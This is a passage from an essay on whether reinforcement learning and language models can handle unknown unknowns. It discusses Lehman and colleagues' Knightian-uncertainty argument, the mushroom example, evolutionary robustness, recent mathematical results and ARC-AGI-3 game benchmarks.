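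GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game at the time. The game had iron and golden swords, so the guess was reasonable, and it wasted only a few rounds.

### The mushroom that looks edible

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. The agent then finds a new species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. A neural network trained on the earlier mushrooms will probably classify it as safe. Lehman and colleagues think the agent should leave it alone, because the species is new and a mistake could be fatal.

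They use the example to illustrate Knightian uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. For Lehman and colleagues, the term roughly means unknown unknowns, possibilities that nobody has thought to consider. They argue that reinforcement learning has a blind spot for these because its usual definitions leave no room for them. (Two of the authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also helped create POET.)

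One such definition assumes that an agent will work in the environment it trained in and that this environment will not change. Designers can vary the training environment, but they have to think of the variations. A designer who varies the weather and the traffic may not think of a trailer carrying traffic lights, which a human driver would understand at once.

Separate episodes also hide effects that carry over from one to the next. A robot may finish each task slightly faster by straining its motors. The wear makes almost no difference within an episode, but it adds up over the robot's life. Training a single agent doesn't show what happens when a company releases hundreds of copies, which may all fail in the same rare weather.

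Meta-learning trains an agent like AdA on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. Lehman and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because a researcher still has to specify the range of tasks. If the agent has practised every relevant skill many times, its best strategy is to identify which familiar kind of task it faces and apply the solution it already knows. The training doesn't reward the ability to learn a quite different kind of task. AdA's failure with the tool fits this criticism, although this is evidence from only one task.

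### How evolution copes with surprises

Lehman and colleagues contrast this with biological evolution, which has no formal model of the future. Zebra mussels, for instance, evolved in Europe but spread rapidly in the North American Great Lakes after arriving in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s.

They attribute this robustness to four factors that work together. Species have to survive for very long periods, which weeds out ways of life that depend on conditions staying the same. Evolution also keeps producing a wide variety of organisms, each in effect a bet on what the future will be like. As organisms adapt, they create new situations for one another, which keep testing these bets. And almost anything about an organism can change, including how its brain learns, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm usually stays as its designers wrote it.

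Lehman and colleagues call this approach "diversify-and-filter" and contrast it with "anticipate-and-train", in which developers collect as many situations as they can think of and train one policy on them. They don't recommend simply switching to evolutionary algorithms, since most of these also search for the best solution to a fixed problem.

Evolution's record is less impressive for individual organisms, because it works by eliminating those that fail and needs many so that some survive. The mussels are also a favourable example, since people are more likely to notice a species that takes over a lake than one that dies in the ballast tank. Even a group that lasts a long time can die out, as trilobites did after more than 200 million years.

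Evolved caution also depends on recurring features. Lehman and colleagues mention that mice have a general fear of open spaces, where they are vulnerable. This fear can help a mouse in a field it has never seen because open ground has exposed mice to predators many times before. Unfamiliarity can also be a recurring feature. If unfamiliar foods have often been dangerous, an agent can learn to treat unfamiliarity as a warning, even though each new food is different.

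### Whether unknown unknowns need a new theory

One could object that ordinary probability can explain why the agent should leave the mushroom alone. Suppose a meal is worth 1, death 0 and walking past 0.95. Eating is then worthwhile only if the mushroom is more than 95 percent likely to be safe. An agent that put the chance at 80 percent, because it had never seen the species, would walk past. The economist Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as an opponent, rejected Knight's distinction and held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

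Lehman and colleagues answer that a network can always output a number, but the number is not guaranteed to be meaningful when the input is far from the training data. Even if the agent recognises that a situation is new, the right response depends on the circumstances. They also cite the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who argue that nobody could have estimated the probability of the wheel's invention without first thinking of the wheel.

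The wheel argument is stronger than the mushroom example. Everyone knows that a mushroom can be poisonous, so the agent can list the possible outcomes even if it can't judge how likely they are, which makes the mushroom closer to a known unknown. The example does show that a classifier can be confidently wrong, but making the classifier less confident about unfamiliar species would solve much of the problem. Cases where nobody has thought of the outcome are harder.

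Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, tried to bring such cases into the usual framework. Their agent starts with a list of known states and adds each new one it discovers. When it first reaches an unknown state, it takes the action with the highest average value across the states it knows. With the values above, if one known mushroom species in ten is deadly, eating averages 0.9 and the agent walks past. If only one in fifty is deadly, eating averages 0.98 and the agent eats the new species, whatever it looks like.

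They prove that the agent's total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. But every episode starts from the same state, so an agent that eats a deadly mushroom loses only one episode. The proof also assumes that the number of possible states is finite, that the actions are known from the start, and that, with high probability, unknown states are worth no more than the average known one. This last assumption supports Lehman and colleagues' complaint that formal treatments of the unknown require someone to assume in advance what it will be like.

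*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) responds to Lehman and colleagues and largely agrees with them. In its account, optimisation handles known unknowns, while an open-ended search for novelty handles unknown unknowns and supplies new goals and building blocks for optimisation. POET combines the two this way on a small scale, although its designers anticipated every kind of obstacle.

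### What broad training can supply

Language models pose a more serious challenge to the argument. The agent with the mushroom had only two features, whereas a language model trains on text on almost every subject people have written about, so it may already have useful features for situations it was not trained on. It can work out the rest from what it reads and observes during the task. Researchers call this in-context learning.

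In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, for a set of points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

The model can't have learned the answer from its training data, because nobody had found it in 80 years. It reached a new result using what it had learned from other mathematics. This is strong evidence against the idea that a trained network can only choose among solutions it has already seen. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that models trained on fixed data are not open-ended for an observer who can model the data, but they allowed that a model might combine ideas in its context in an open-ended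 way if something external could check the results. Mathematical proofs can be checked externally.

The disproof is weaker evidence about unknown unknowns because it gave a new answer to an old, precisely stated question. A failed proof also leaves the conjecture unchanged, so a model can attempt to prove or disprove it any number of times from the same starting point. Lehman and colleagues are concerned with situations that nobody has described beforehand, where an agent may have to act before it knows what the problem is.

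### Games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize introduced in March 2026, comes closer to such situations. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent sees only a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells it what the objects are, how they behave or what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people who are also new to the game.

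The best score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding math problem, so skill at mathematics evidently didn't carry over automatically to unfamiliar games.

Part of the trouble was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test. Its weights didn't change, so it must already have had much of the ability it needed.

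Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software through which a model plays the games, and the standard one lets the model keep notes. With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 percent by building a more elaborate agent system around it.

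Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, is one way to do this. The model writes a program that encodes its hypothesis of how the game works, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and corrects it when a prediction fails. It then plans its moves inside the program. The agent can restart this copy of the game any number of times, so it can test a plan repeatedly before making a real move.

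These results weaken part of the argument made by Lehman and colleagues, who had cited the difficulty of an earlier ARC test as a sign that language models perform poorly on skills their training data barely covers. They also doubted that reasoning alone would solve the problem. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) goes further and predicts that longer reasoning will make language models less accurate when they have no good estimate of how reliable their prior beliefs are. In the ARC games, reasoning about a new situation clearly helps if the agent can remember what it has tried and test its ideas.

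### When the first mistake is the last

Unlike many real situations, the games allow mistakes without lasting harm, though wasted moves lower the score. Schema's score of about 99 percent on the public games also depended on replays. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first, another model replayed those on which Opus had scored below 80, and the researchers kept the better score for each game.

An agent that finds a new species of mushroom could also write a program to predict what will happen if it eats one. The most important part of the program would be an assumption about whether the species is poisonous, which the agent can't check because it has no past observations of it. In an ARC game, the agent could test an assumption by pressing a button, but here it would have to eat the mushroom. Simulating the meal many times wouldn't help, because every run would use the same assumption.

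Broad training may still help, because it includes accounts of people's mistakes. Training text includes many warnings against eating unidentified wild mushrooms, so a language model would probably refuse this one. It would be applying a known rule to a new species, much as people avoid cliffs they have never seen. It might also suggest a safer first step, such as asking an expert. Neither its refusal nor its success in mathematics shows how it would handle a danger that has no precedent in its training and can't be tested safely.

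Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different policies that all do well in ordinary conditions, then testing them on unusual cases and discarding those that fail. Variety can also help after release. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots, and each has a 1 percent chance of mishandling a certain rare event and being destroyed. If the robots have different policies that fail independently, an event that affects all of them would destroy about 10, and the company could update the rest before the next one. If they share one policy, the event has a 1 percent chance of destroying all 1,000. The expected loss is the same, but with varied policies the company almost certainly still has most of its fleet and can apply what it learned. This works for a fleet of cheap delivery robots but not for a single spacecraft.
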